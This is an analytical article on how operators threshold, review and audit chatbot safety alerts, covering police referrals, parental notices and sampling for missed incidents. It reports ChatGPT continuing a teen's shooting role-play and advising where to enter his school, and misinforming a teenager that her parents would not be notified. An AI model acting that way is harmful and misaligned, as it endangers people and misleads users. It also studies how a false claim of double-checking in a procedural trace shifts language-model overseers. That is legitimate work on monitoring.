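Severity tiers sort alerts by how bad the danger would be, while a likelihood alarm has several levels that show how likely the danger is to be real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988 and tested a four-level version. It helped people only when they were busy, and the test had just four participants.

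*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) describes a larger experiment with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did subtractions to order chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers of the finished product. An alarm system checked 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty. Some participants had an ordinary alarm with a single red signal. For others, the system flagged the same containers but split the alerts into red alarms and amber warnings.

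| Signal | Alerts | Share that were real | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 68 | 43% | about 70% |
| Likelihood system, red alarm | 16 | 88% | 99% |
| Likelihood system, amber warning | 52 | 29% | 31% |

People who had no way to check the alerts acted on nearly all the red alarms, but used probability matching for the warnings, responding to them about as often as they expected them to be true.

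The levels mainly prevented unnecessary repairs. At these response rates, people with the ordinary alarm would repair about 20 of the 29 faulty containers that raised an alert and 27 of the 39 sound ones, while people with the likelihood system would repair 18 or 19 faulty ones and 13 sound ones. More than half of the real faults were among the amber warnings, and people ignored about two in three of those warnings.

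Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found a similar result in a follow-up with 44 students, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Likelihood alarms with three or four levels (counting the green "all clear") reduced unnecessary repairs but made no reliable difference to missed faults. With four levels, students acted on about one of the 34 lowest-level warnings, although about six were real. If an operator adds a "low" level to a safety queue, reviewers will probably neglect it.

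Other participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment could check a container before deciding, which is closer to a reviewer's job. Those with the ordinary alarm checked 92% of alerts. Those with the likelihood system checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the other 63% without checking. The two groups made about equally few mistakes, but the likelihood group got more of their other work done. Saving time this way could be dangerous for a safety team, because nobody should call the police about a conversation they have not read. In the experiment, acting on a false alarm only meant repairing a sound container, which is a small waste.

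A stricter threshold may work as well as extra levels. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared likelihood alarms with two ordinary alarms, one strict and one loose. People missed the fewest faults overall with the strict ordinary alarm, even though it did not sound for about a fifth of them, because they took its alarms more seriously and this more than made up for the faults it missed. This supports the earlier argument for fewer and better alerts, although 30% of the containers in these experiments were faulty, far more than the share of conversations that are incidents.

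Some experiments found no benefit from likelihood levels. Colcombe's dissertation used a cockpit display of nearby aircraft. People did worse at their other tasks when a lower threshold caused more false alarms, and likelihood alerts did not make up for this.

### Judging before or after seeing the score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it properly. It can make a reviewer pursue a harmless customer because the score is high, or dismiss a real threat because the score is only just above the threshold. The students with the joystick, for example, accepted some of their aid's false alarms although they could see the gauge themselves. An explanation doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations improved people's use of a machine's advice, and others in which explanations made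 people rely on it too much.

One possible remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional judgement. Suppose that without the score she would recognise 13 of the 16 incidents in the invented month. Suppose also that six of the 16 have low scores, and that seeing a low score would make her dismiss half of those she would otherwise have recognised. Seeing the scores first would then make her miss two or three more incidents. But a high score might also make her look again at one of the three she would have missed. Hiding the score helps only if low scores would make her miss more incidents than high scores would help her catch.

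The experiments with likelihood alarms cannot settle this, because participants always saw the alarm level before deciding. An operator could test it by giving reviewers past conversations with known outcomes, showing the score first for a random half and last for the others. The test should include incidents with low scores and harmless messages with high ones, since the order would matter most in those cases.

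Hiding the score is also not enough if the team reads alerts in order of score, because reviewers will know that the first ones scored highest. The operator could shuffle alerts within a tier, but a reviewer who is phoned in the middle of the night will still know that the software rated the case as serious.

Even if the order made no difference to her decisions, collecting some judgements without the score would be useful, because operators use reviewers' decisions to check whether the classifier is accurate. If reviewers tend to agree with whatever score they see, the classifier will look more accurate than it is.

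### Detailed accounts of a machine's work

Some software gives an account of how it reached its answer. Chen and colleagues call this account a procedural trace. A trace might list each step and include a claim that the software checked every requirement, whether or not it did. A reader could easily take a long trace as proof of careful work.

Chen and colleagues tested this on five language models acting as overseers, with no human participants. In 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. The restaurant either met them all or broke exactly one. The overseer also saw customer reviews, one of which always revealed any broken requirement, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers varied the trace from none to a detailed one, and one version included a false claim that the assistant had double-checked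 the broken requirement.

When the reviews were not labelled with the restaurant they described, giving the overseer models a detailed trace instead of none cut the share of wrong recommendations they accepted from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. The models applied a stricter cutoff for accepting recommendations, while their ability to tell right from wrong hardly changed.

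In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling each review eliminated that complaint and cut wrong rejections by up to 32 percentage points. The trace still had an effect with labels, and one model, Qwen3-Next, rejected 25% of correct recommendations without a trace and 65% with the most elaborate one. The trace barely affected two Claude Opus models.

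Qwen3-Next's stated confidence did not help identify these mistakes. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

These results matter more directly to an operator that has a language model reread alerts before a person sees them, because they aren't evidence about how people respond to traces. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of the recommendations are wrong, the detailed trace is worth having only if accepting an error is at least 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work. This break-even ratio rises as real problems become rarer. If a triage model reacted to traces in the same way, the ratio would be about 79 in the invented month, where 84 alerts are false for every 16 that are real, and about 1,600 in the looser queue from the million-conversation example. An operator that counts a missed threat as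 500 times as bad as a false alarm would then want the trace in the invented month's queue but not in the looser one.

The labels are easy enough to add that they are worth trying for human reviewers too. A safety alert may bring together passages from several conversations, and "I've got a bat" means something different if the customer is quoting his neighbour. The alert should label each passage with who wrote it, when, and in which conversation.

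### How much of the conversation to show

Showing reviewers more context helps them recognise a joke, but it also exposes the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. At the stricter threshold in the million-conversation example, reviewers read about 1,000 harmless conversations a day. If each alert also displayed the person's previous ten conversations, the total would rise to about 11,000. One of them might be a customer's request for a priority repair because he depends on a heart monitor, which is irrelevant to whether he is threatening an engineer.

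The company could reveal information in stages. The reviewer would first see the flagged message and the few messages on either side, with names, addresses and account numbers masked. She could open more after recording a reason. Masking should leave visible the facts she needs to judge the danger. For instance, it could hide the customer's address but should still show that somebody is going to his home at nine.

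However, people may not open the rest. In the Leuven hospital, the details of each drug interaction were behind a "more information" button, and 75.7% of the doctors who answered the survey had not consulted them in the past three months. Only about a tenth of the hospital's doctors answered, and a safety reviewer has more reason to look than a doctor who already knows the patient. Even so, the company should not put the two missed appointments behind a button if they make the message alarming. It could also require reviewers to open the whole conversation before dismissing an alert about violence.

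The notice can leak information. If the software posts the flagged message to a Slack channel, everyone in the channel can read it, including people who have no part in the review. The notice could instead contain the rule, the urgency and a link that only reviewers can open. But someone called at night has to decide from the notice whether to get up, so "possible threat, home visit at 9:00" is better than "new alert".

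Companies should log access to account histories, because a reviewer could use the system to look up a former partner. OpenAI describes limits on what its reviewers can access, and a smaller company could at least record who opened which conversation and have somebody check the log. These controls should not delay an urgent case. A reviewer who decides at ten to nine that the threat is real needs the engineer's phone number immediately, and can explain afterwards why she looked it up.

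## From internal review to warning police, parents and schools

Suppose the broadband reviewer opens the alert promptly, reads the whole conversation and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the customer has a weapon by the door. The engineer is no safer until the organisation acts, and that depends on a second threshold, the amount of evidence it requires before acting on a reviewed case. Software applies the first threshold, on the score, identically to every message, but people apply the second, often from a sentence or two of written policy that two careful readers can interpret differently.

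Each response needs its own threshold because some mistakes do more harm than others. If the company sends two engineers and they find only a router by the door, it has wasted a morning's wages, and the customer may never know why two people came. If it calls the police, officers may come to an innocent man's door because of an ambiguous sentence. Under the cost rule for alerts, a company that considered a missed attack 50 times as bad as a needless police visit would call the police at a probability of about 2%, provided the call was the only way to prevent the attack. If the company had already cancelled the appointment, the call would do less to prevent an attack.

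The company that built the model usually can't take such easy precautions as sending a second engineer. OpenAI, for example, can change how ChatGPT responds, restrict or ban the user, or tell somebody else.

### OpenAI's rule for calling the police

According to the procedure OpenAI published in April 2026, when reviewers escalate a case for deeper investigation, staff assess the risk against "structured criteria", which OpenAI does not list. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The test for notifying the police is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

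Requiring a threat to be "imminent" excludes different people than requiring it to be "credible". A boy who says he will destroy his school tonight with a weapon that doesn't exist poses an imminent threat but not a credible one. If a man has bought a rifle and is choosing a date next spring, the threat is credible, but a requirement of imminence would exclude him even though the police would have much more time to stop him. Reviewers can't confirm either quality from a conversation alone, because they can't see whether the rifle exists.

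OpenAI's threshold for police referrals used to be higher. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) limited referrals to "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", and said only that the company "may" make one. The 2026 wording drops "serious physical" and commits OpenAI to notifying the police. Someone planning an attack may well not mention the target, means or time, so a rule requiring all three could miss them. OpenAI's flexible criteria avoid this problem, but they are harder to apply consistently, and outsiders can't easily use them to judge whether OpenAI should have referred a particular case.

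According to the 2025 page, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For teenagers, however, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) allows the company to share whatever information parents or emergency responders need to protect them.

OpenAI has since added smaller steps. In a post on 30 October, the company announced two of them, automatic chat endings and temporary pauses, for release over the following weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

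| Response | OpenAI's stated reason for using it | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ends the chat | Signs that the user is fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone | The user |
| OpenAI pauses the account | ChatGPT has ended several chats for that reason | The user, and perhaps later a linked parent |
| OpenAI bans the user | A breach of its policies on violence | The user, and a linked parent if the user is a teenager |
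| OpenAI makes a referral | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced the notice to parents about a banned teenager. The notice about a paused account is still in development. If the user is an adult, OpenAI tells no one else about any step short of a referral. After a ban, OpenAI can no longer see what the user is planning unless he opens another account and OpenAI recognises him.

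### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Some employees thought the messages might point to real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the user allegedly carried out a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

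OpenAI accepts that it banned the account without alerting the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for this in a letter. The description of the disagreement comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Mint, an Indian business newspaper. The victims' families allege in seven lawsuits that OpenAI was negligent and aided and abetted the shooting. British Columbia has also sued. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, the province says in its lawsuit that OpenAI had identified the account eight months before the attack, which is consistent with the June date.

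The Journal's sources describe a wider dispute over when OpenAI should call the police. In the summer of 2025, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to review about ten cases and settle the question. The investigators wanted to call the police far more often, while the legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's own view, argued for more user privacy. One case involved a Tennessee high-school student who seemed to be planning a school shooting, and whom OpenAI had referred. Discussing real cases is a sensible way to write such a rule, because people can often agree about an example when they can't agree on a definition. But ten cases are far too few to show how often the rule would be wrong.

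Knowing about the attack makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Staff also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who asked ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school, and ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and advised him where to enter the building. His case sounds at least as alarming as the one from Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's leaders did not refer him either, and as far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

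Suppose 300 users a year write about shootings in this much detail, and one of them goes on to attack. Afterwards everybody reads that one user's file, but reviewers had all 300 before the attack, and a rule that led them to report the right user to the police would probably have led them to report most of the others too. People can reasonably disagree about whether a chance to stop one attack justifies up to 299 needless police visits, and learning afterwards which file mattered doesn't settle that disagreement.

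Hindsight bias doesn't fully excuse OpenAI's decision, though, because employees reportedly argued for a referral before the attack. Their advice is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since the investigators wanted more referrals in general and may have recommended others that would have proved unnecessary. But OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, so it accepts that the messages justify a call to the police under its present rule. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have adopted that rule sooner or whether the police could have prevented the attack.

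### Counting the referrals

Before the change, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the Journal's sources. In its October post, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, a full year would bring more than 800, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. The number of ChatGPT users has also grown since 2025, but far less than 27-fold.

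The looser rule is the most obvious explanation for the rise, but better detection or more alarming conversations could account for part of it. So could a different way of counting, since a case sent to both the FBI and a local force might count once or twice. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. The only earlier figure therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper and may not have been counting the same thing.

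OpenAI publishes other totals that a reader could mistake for referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. In those cases the authorities approached OpenAI, and its policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2025) sets danger of death or serious physical injury as the test for handing over data. The *Trust & transparency* page also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, which go through a separate channel.

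Referrals rose from between 15 and 30 a year to 200 a quarter, but these totals don't show how many referrals were right. They would be the same whether the extra cases included many planned attacks or were nearly all teenagers writing horror stories. They also leave out every case that staff investigated and decided not to refer, including the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025.

Even a full list of outcomes would be hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI refers 200 users to the police, who talk ten of them out of attacking somebody. None of the 200 then hurts anyone, so the outcomes look the same as if all 200 had been harmless. A referral can also be justified even if the user turns out to be harmless, just as a well-chosen alert threshold can produce mostly false alarms.

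In the October post, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the plan. If OpenAI included the number of cases it investigated, readers could work out what share it refers. OpenAI could publish little about outcomes unless the police told it what they found.

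### An arrest in Florida

A referral by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, led to an arrest in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites local reporting and court records, a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's software looks for potentially threatening phrases and content and can pass serious cases to human reviewers, who in this case reported her to the police. Officers detained her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge dated 30 September for a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism.

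The conversation gave the reviewers a named target and a possible weapon, which is more than they will often have. Four days passed between the first message and the charge. That was fast enough here but would have been too slow if she had meant to act the next morning.

The arrest shows that the police took the report seriously, but neither it nor the charge proves that she committed a crime or would have attacked anyone. She described the conversation as a "diary". The Florida law covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", so a court may have to decide whether that includes a message to a chatbot that perhaps only Anthropic's reviewers would ever have read.

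Similar referrals have ended differently. In August a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a chat with Claude and said he had bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest the user. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI over a message in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. The San Francisco threat sounds about as specific as the one against the sheriff's office, so the result of a referral probably depends a good deal on local police, prosecutors and law. An operator that counted arrests as successes would partly be measuring those local factors.

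Anthropic's published standard is broader than OpenAI's. Its privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, and it doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The policy permits these disclosures but doesn't specify when reviewers will make them.

### What a needless visit costs

In the dispute over referrals, OpenAI warned that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families. Referrals could also cause other harms. Officers who have been told about a planned shooting will arrive prepared for a gunman, and may meet a frightened person in a mental-health crisis. An arrest can stay on someone's record long after everyone accepts that they were joking. People who have violent thoughts but no wish to act on them might stop mentioning them to a chatbot, which then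 couldn't point them towards help. OpenAI's figures don't show how often any of this happens.

A local officer who knocks and asks a few questions does far less damage than an armed team arriving at dawn. The operator can influence the police response a little by including its doubts in the referral. The broadband reviewer should report that the customer has something by the door, but also that he never mentioned a weapon, had just missed two days' work for nothing, and may have a router to return. If she sends only the flagged sentence and the words "threat of violence", the officers will have to guess the context.

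### A test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Telling a parent is a smaller step than calling the police, and OpenAI does it for self-harm as well as violence. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version with extra protections for users under 18. That October, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, published its Youth AI Safety Institute's test of the notices to parents.

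Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than a dozen new accounts, each registered to a fictional teenager and linked to a parent's account before the first message. Testers played four characters: one who was suicidal, one who was cutting herself, one who was severely restricting her food and one who was making herself vomit. Each conversation ran for a fixed time, from under five minutes to an hour, and contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. One tester asked for a plan to end her life. No parent account ever received a notice, though OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour.

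The institute did receive four notices during several weeks of other testing. Before the August launch, testers sent 990 messages from one 13-year-old's account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two notices came, one three hours after the first such message and the other three days after it. After the launch, a second account sent 450 messages, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. Two more notices came, both within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. Neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the child had written the message minutes or hours earlier.

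After reading a draft, OpenAI told the institute that parent and teenager accounts must be linked for about three hours before notices can work. OpenAI has since added this to its help page. The institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and stood by its conclusions. OpenAI still objects, and a spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

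How much the test proves depends on how many conversations took place after those three hours, which the institute doesn't report. If there were 13, a system that notified parents of one in five such conversations would still have sent no notices about 5% of the time. If there were six, the same would be true of a system that notified parents of two in five. Either rate would be poor for disclosures this explicit. If there were none, the test provides no evidence about detection, but it did uncover a three-hour gap in protection that OpenAI had not mentioned on its help page and that matters to parents who link accounts because of an immediate worry.

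Two of the four characters had eating disorders. OpenAI switched on notices for eating disorders only on 10 September, partway through the testing period, so earlier conversations about them could not have triggered a notice.

The institute concludes that notices seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Its figures don't really establish this. The two older accounts sent 792 messages that called for a crisis resource and got four notices, or one for every 198. Suppose the 13 new accounts sent 20 such messages each, 260 in all. If history made no difference and the same rate applied, the chance of their getting no notices would still be about 27%. The calculation is rough, partly because some of the 792 messages concerned conditions that the notices don't cover. A system that sent a notice for only one crisis message in 200 would reassure parents no more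 than one that waited for a history to build up.

A low rate may also partly reflect OpenAI's second threshold. Its human reviewers look for signs of acute distress or serious self-harm, while the psychiatrists marked any message that warranted referral to a hotline or a doctor. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier missed the conversations or reviewers read them and decided not to tell the parent.

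The institute gets part of its money from the industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, so it probably did not set out to embarrass OpenAI. But its parent organisation sponsored a California law on chatbots and children, and a finding that current safeguards fail helps the case for such laws. In *Report says teen safety features on ChatGPT don't work*, Chatterjee's radio report for the US network NPR, the institute's director says that the notices "hardly triggered at all". OpenAI told NPR that it had serious concerns about the method. The company could settle most of the argument by running the same conversations on accounts with working links and publishing the results.

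### What Adam's Law will require

The California law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI endorsed the bill. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and its rules on responding to a crisis apply from 1 July 2027.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) covers companion chatbots that children are allowed to use. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline, or do both. It can notify a parent only if the parent's and child's accounts are linked and the notice does not put the child at risk of serious harm. It must do so as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is notifying the parent.

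An operator can therefore comply at this stage without telling any parent. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the law's authors, makes the duty sound stronger because it mentions notifying a parent after a credible threat but omits the helpline alternative. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, however, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

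Without the exception for notices that would endanger the child, automatically notifying every linked parent would sometimes alert the person the child most fears. The suicidal character in the institute's test lived with an abusive father, and one of the testers' messages warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A reviewer has to spot this danger in the conversation, and a child who is afraid of a parent may not mention it.

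The duty to respond begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat exists, so a company whose classifier missed half of all suicidal children would have fewer notices to send. The law sets no minimum sensitivity, but other provisions encourage better detection. Operators must assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and submit to independent audits. Auditors could look for missed cases, although their reports to the attorney general will be confidential. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf.

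The law also requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. ChatGPT did not always make this clear in the institute's tests. In one conversation on a linked account, it told the tester it wouldn't contact her parents. A teenager who believes that may say more, and then feel betrayed when the notice arrives.

The helpline option works only if the chatbot offers help at the right moment. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 77% of its replies to messages about suicide and self-harm that warranted a crisis resource, down from 88% before the August launch. The drop isn't necessarily due to the new version for teenagers, since the model may have changed for other reasons between the two rounds of testing. These duties to notify a parent or connect a child to a helpline concern self-harm, so they would not have required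 OpenAI to call anybody about the user in Tumbler Ridge.

### Monitoring software in schools

Schools have for years used software that sends automatic alerts about pupils' writing. Most of this software scans what pupils write or store in their school accounts, such as emails, essays and photographs, but it doesn't usually examine language models' replies. School staff receive the alerts and decide whether to talk to the pupil, ring the parents or call the police.

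Some of the best published figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records in 2025. The district's Gaggle software raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. Precision was a little over a third, about twice the 16% in the invented month of 10,000 conversations.

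The comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because "not a non-issue" is a much easier standard to meet than "a real danger". An alert about a pupil's crude joke could meet it. The officials may also have misjudged alerts in either direction, and their records can't show how many pupils in trouble the software missed. Figures from one district are weak evidence about others, but most companies that sell such tools don't publish their error rates.

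The finding about homework alerts probably applies best to chatbots. An essay about a suicide in a novel can contain the same words as a student's account of her own suicidal thoughts, and students ask ChatGPT for help with such essays too. Other findings apply less well. Pupils know, or should know, that the school owns their accounts, so they may be franker with a private chatbot. School staff can also ask the English teacher what the class is reading, whereas an OpenAI reviewer has only the conversation.

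The Associated Press also reported that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made in a school chat. Her friends had been teasing her, and the context made it fairly clear that she wasn't threatening anyone. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as a teachable moment. The software had found a message that an adult should probably have read, but talking with the girl and her mother would have been enough.

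## Finding missed incidents and revising thresholds

The Kansas school district could count its software's false alarms but not its misses. Any operator that reads only its alerts has the same problem. It has to look for misses outside those alerts, and they are hard to find when they are rare.

### Why sensitivity looks too high

In the invented month, reviewers who read only the alerts can find at most the 16 incidents that triggered an alert. They would therefore calculate a sensitivity of 100%, even if the classifier had missed 400 incidents instead of four.

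Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so about 50 of those 400 probably have the disease. Scaling up the abnormal group the same way gives about 67 cases, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

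When few misses are found, one more or one fewer can change the corrected figure substantially. If the doctors had found two cases among the 40 normal scans, the corrected figure would be 77%, and with one case it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of a cervical-cancer test that reported a sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have cut that to 70%.

The problem is worse for safety alerts. Suppose the broadband company reads 99 of the 9,900 conversations that raised no alert. It will most likely find no incident and estimate a sensitivity of 100%. If it finds one of the four misses, it has to count that miss as 100, because it read only one in 100 of these conversations, and the estimate drops to 16/116, or 14%. The true sensitivity is 80%, and this audit cannot produce an estimate close to that.

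### What a random sample can rule out

Now suppose the operator with a million conversations a day reads 3,000 randomly chosen ones that raised no alert, and finds no incident. If the true share of incidents among them is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. That still allows about 1,000 misses a day, ten times the number of incidents in the whole example. (A quick way to get the limit is to divide 3 by the number of conversations read.)

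The stricter threshold actually misses 20 incidents a day. A sample of 3,000 conversations would contain none of them about 94% of the time. Even if the threshold missed 200 a day, the sample would contain none more than half the time. To lower the upper limit on missed incidents to 20 a day, the operator would have to read about 150,000 conversations without finding an incident, which would take 10,000 hours at four minutes each.

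These figures also assume that the readers recognise every incident. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) allowed for missed flaws when they checked records of AI agents' test runs for problems such as leaked answers. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, a reader who never misses a flaw must find none in about 60 records. Mohl and colleagues assumed that people would notice 80% of flaws and an AI scanner 50%, which raised the number to about 75 records for people and 120 for the scanner. By the same reasoning, if the operator's readers recognise only half of all threats, finding none in a sample of 3,000 is still consistent with about 2,000 misses a day.

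Random audits also have a privacy cost, since almost every conversation in the sample belongs to somebody whom nobody had reason to suspect.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses are usually more common just below the threshold than far below it, so an operator can find more of them by reading more conversations from just below it. The operator then has to reweight the results, so that if it reads one in five conversations from a group, each incident it finds in that group counts as five.

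The table shows this for the stricter threshold, again with 3,000 conversations to read. The upper band contains the conversations that only the looser threshold would have flagged.

| Score | Conversations | Actual misses | Number read | Each one read counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,014 | 15 | 2,000 | 4.5 |
| Lower | 989,906 | 5 | 1,000 | 990 |

The operator should now find about three incidents in the upper band instead of almost certainly finding none. Finding three would put the estimate at 13 or 14 missed incidents in that band, with a plausible range of about 4 to 36. That estimate is good enough to help decide whether to lower the threshold.

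In the lower band, there could still be nearly 3,000 missed incidents even if the operator finds none in 1,000 conversations, so it knows less about low-scoring incidents than it would from a plain random sample. A message about something waiting by the door could easily score 0.05. To find incidents like that, the operator could choose conversations by something other than the score, such as those held the day before an engineer's visit or those in a language that the scorer handles badly.

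Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a method that divides cases into groups and, within each group, uses the model's scores to sample more of the cases where errors seem likely. On a dataset of 342,035 cases with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels gave estimates about as accurate as those from a random sample six times as large. But on a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling, apparently because the scores predicted errors poorly. The tests counted all errors, not only misses.

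Other studies report smaller gains. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), drawing 60 items from each of ten groups cut the variance of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combines human ratings with a language model's. In its example, sampling some groups more heavily reduces the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%.

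### Other ways to find failures

Audits of unflagged conversations test the classifier and its threshold, but an incident can also disappear later in the chain.

| Check | Part of the chain it tests | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Every step up to the reviewer's decision | Dangers that staff did not think of |
| User complaints | The whole chain, after the event | Harm that users do not notice or report |
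| Outside reports | The whole chain, including referral | Most incidents that never become public |
| Second classifier | The first classifier and its threshold | Incidents that both classifiers miss |
| Blind re-review | The reviewer's judgement | Incidents that raised no alert |

In a planted test, staff send invented threats through the live assistant from test accounts. Suppose 30 of 40 threats raise an alert and reviewers recognise 24 of those. The system has caught 60% overall, and the operator knows that the classifier missed ten and the reviewers missed six. Common Sense Media's testers, working outside OpenAI, could not tell these two kinds of miss apart. Someone has to intervene before a reviewer calls the police about an invented threat. The operator should also plant few threats at a time, since 30 extra in the stricter queue would raise the share of alerts that look like real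 threats from 7.4% to 9.9% and might make reviewers more alert than usual.

The chain's sensitivity to real threats may be lower than 60%, because real threats may be less obvious than the ones staff invent. Mohl and colleagues created artificial flaws to help build their scanners, because their development records contained few clear ones. They avoided this problem by leaving the artificial flaws out when they measured the scanners' performance.

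Complaints and outside reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Customers may complain if the assistant insults them, but those planning an attack will not report themselves. Reports are useful mainly because they let the operator trace a case back through its records. In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, OpenAI had already flagged the account, so a lower alert threshold would not have helped.

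An operator can use a second classifier to estimate how many incidents both classifiers missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated catches. Suppose the first classifier catches 80 incidents and the second catches 60, including 48 that the first also caught. The second has then caught 60% of the first one's incidents. If it also catches 60% of the incidents the first missed, there are 100 incidents in all, and eight were missed by both.

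That assumption often fails. If the classifiers learned from similar data, they might both catch 56 of the same incidents instead of 48. The same calculation would then give a total of about 86 and suggest that both classifiers had missed only two incidents, when they had actually missed 16.

Blind re-review takes the least work of these checks. A second reviewer judges dismissed alerts without seeing the first verdict, and the operator mixes in some alerts that the first reviewer took seriously, so the second can't assume every alert was dismissed. If the broadband reviewer had dismissed three real threats along with the 84 false alarms, rereading all 87 would take less than six hours. The second reviewer should not see the classifier's score either. Mohl and colleagues let the people labelling the test records see the scanners' output. This probably helped them notice obscure flaws, but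 it may also have made them accept the scanners' results too often.

### Changing a threshold

Suppose the broadband company considers lowering its threshold for threats from 0.80 to 0.70 because of these checks. It can start by running the last three months of conversations through the current classifier and counting the extra alerts.

Replay works better for raising a threshold than for lowering one. If the company wanted to raise its threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, reviewers would already have read every alert that would be lost, so the company could list the real threats among them. Nobody has read the conversations that scored between 0.70 and 0.80, so if the company wanted to lower the threshold to 0.70, it could use replay to count the extra alerts but not to find out how many were real threats.

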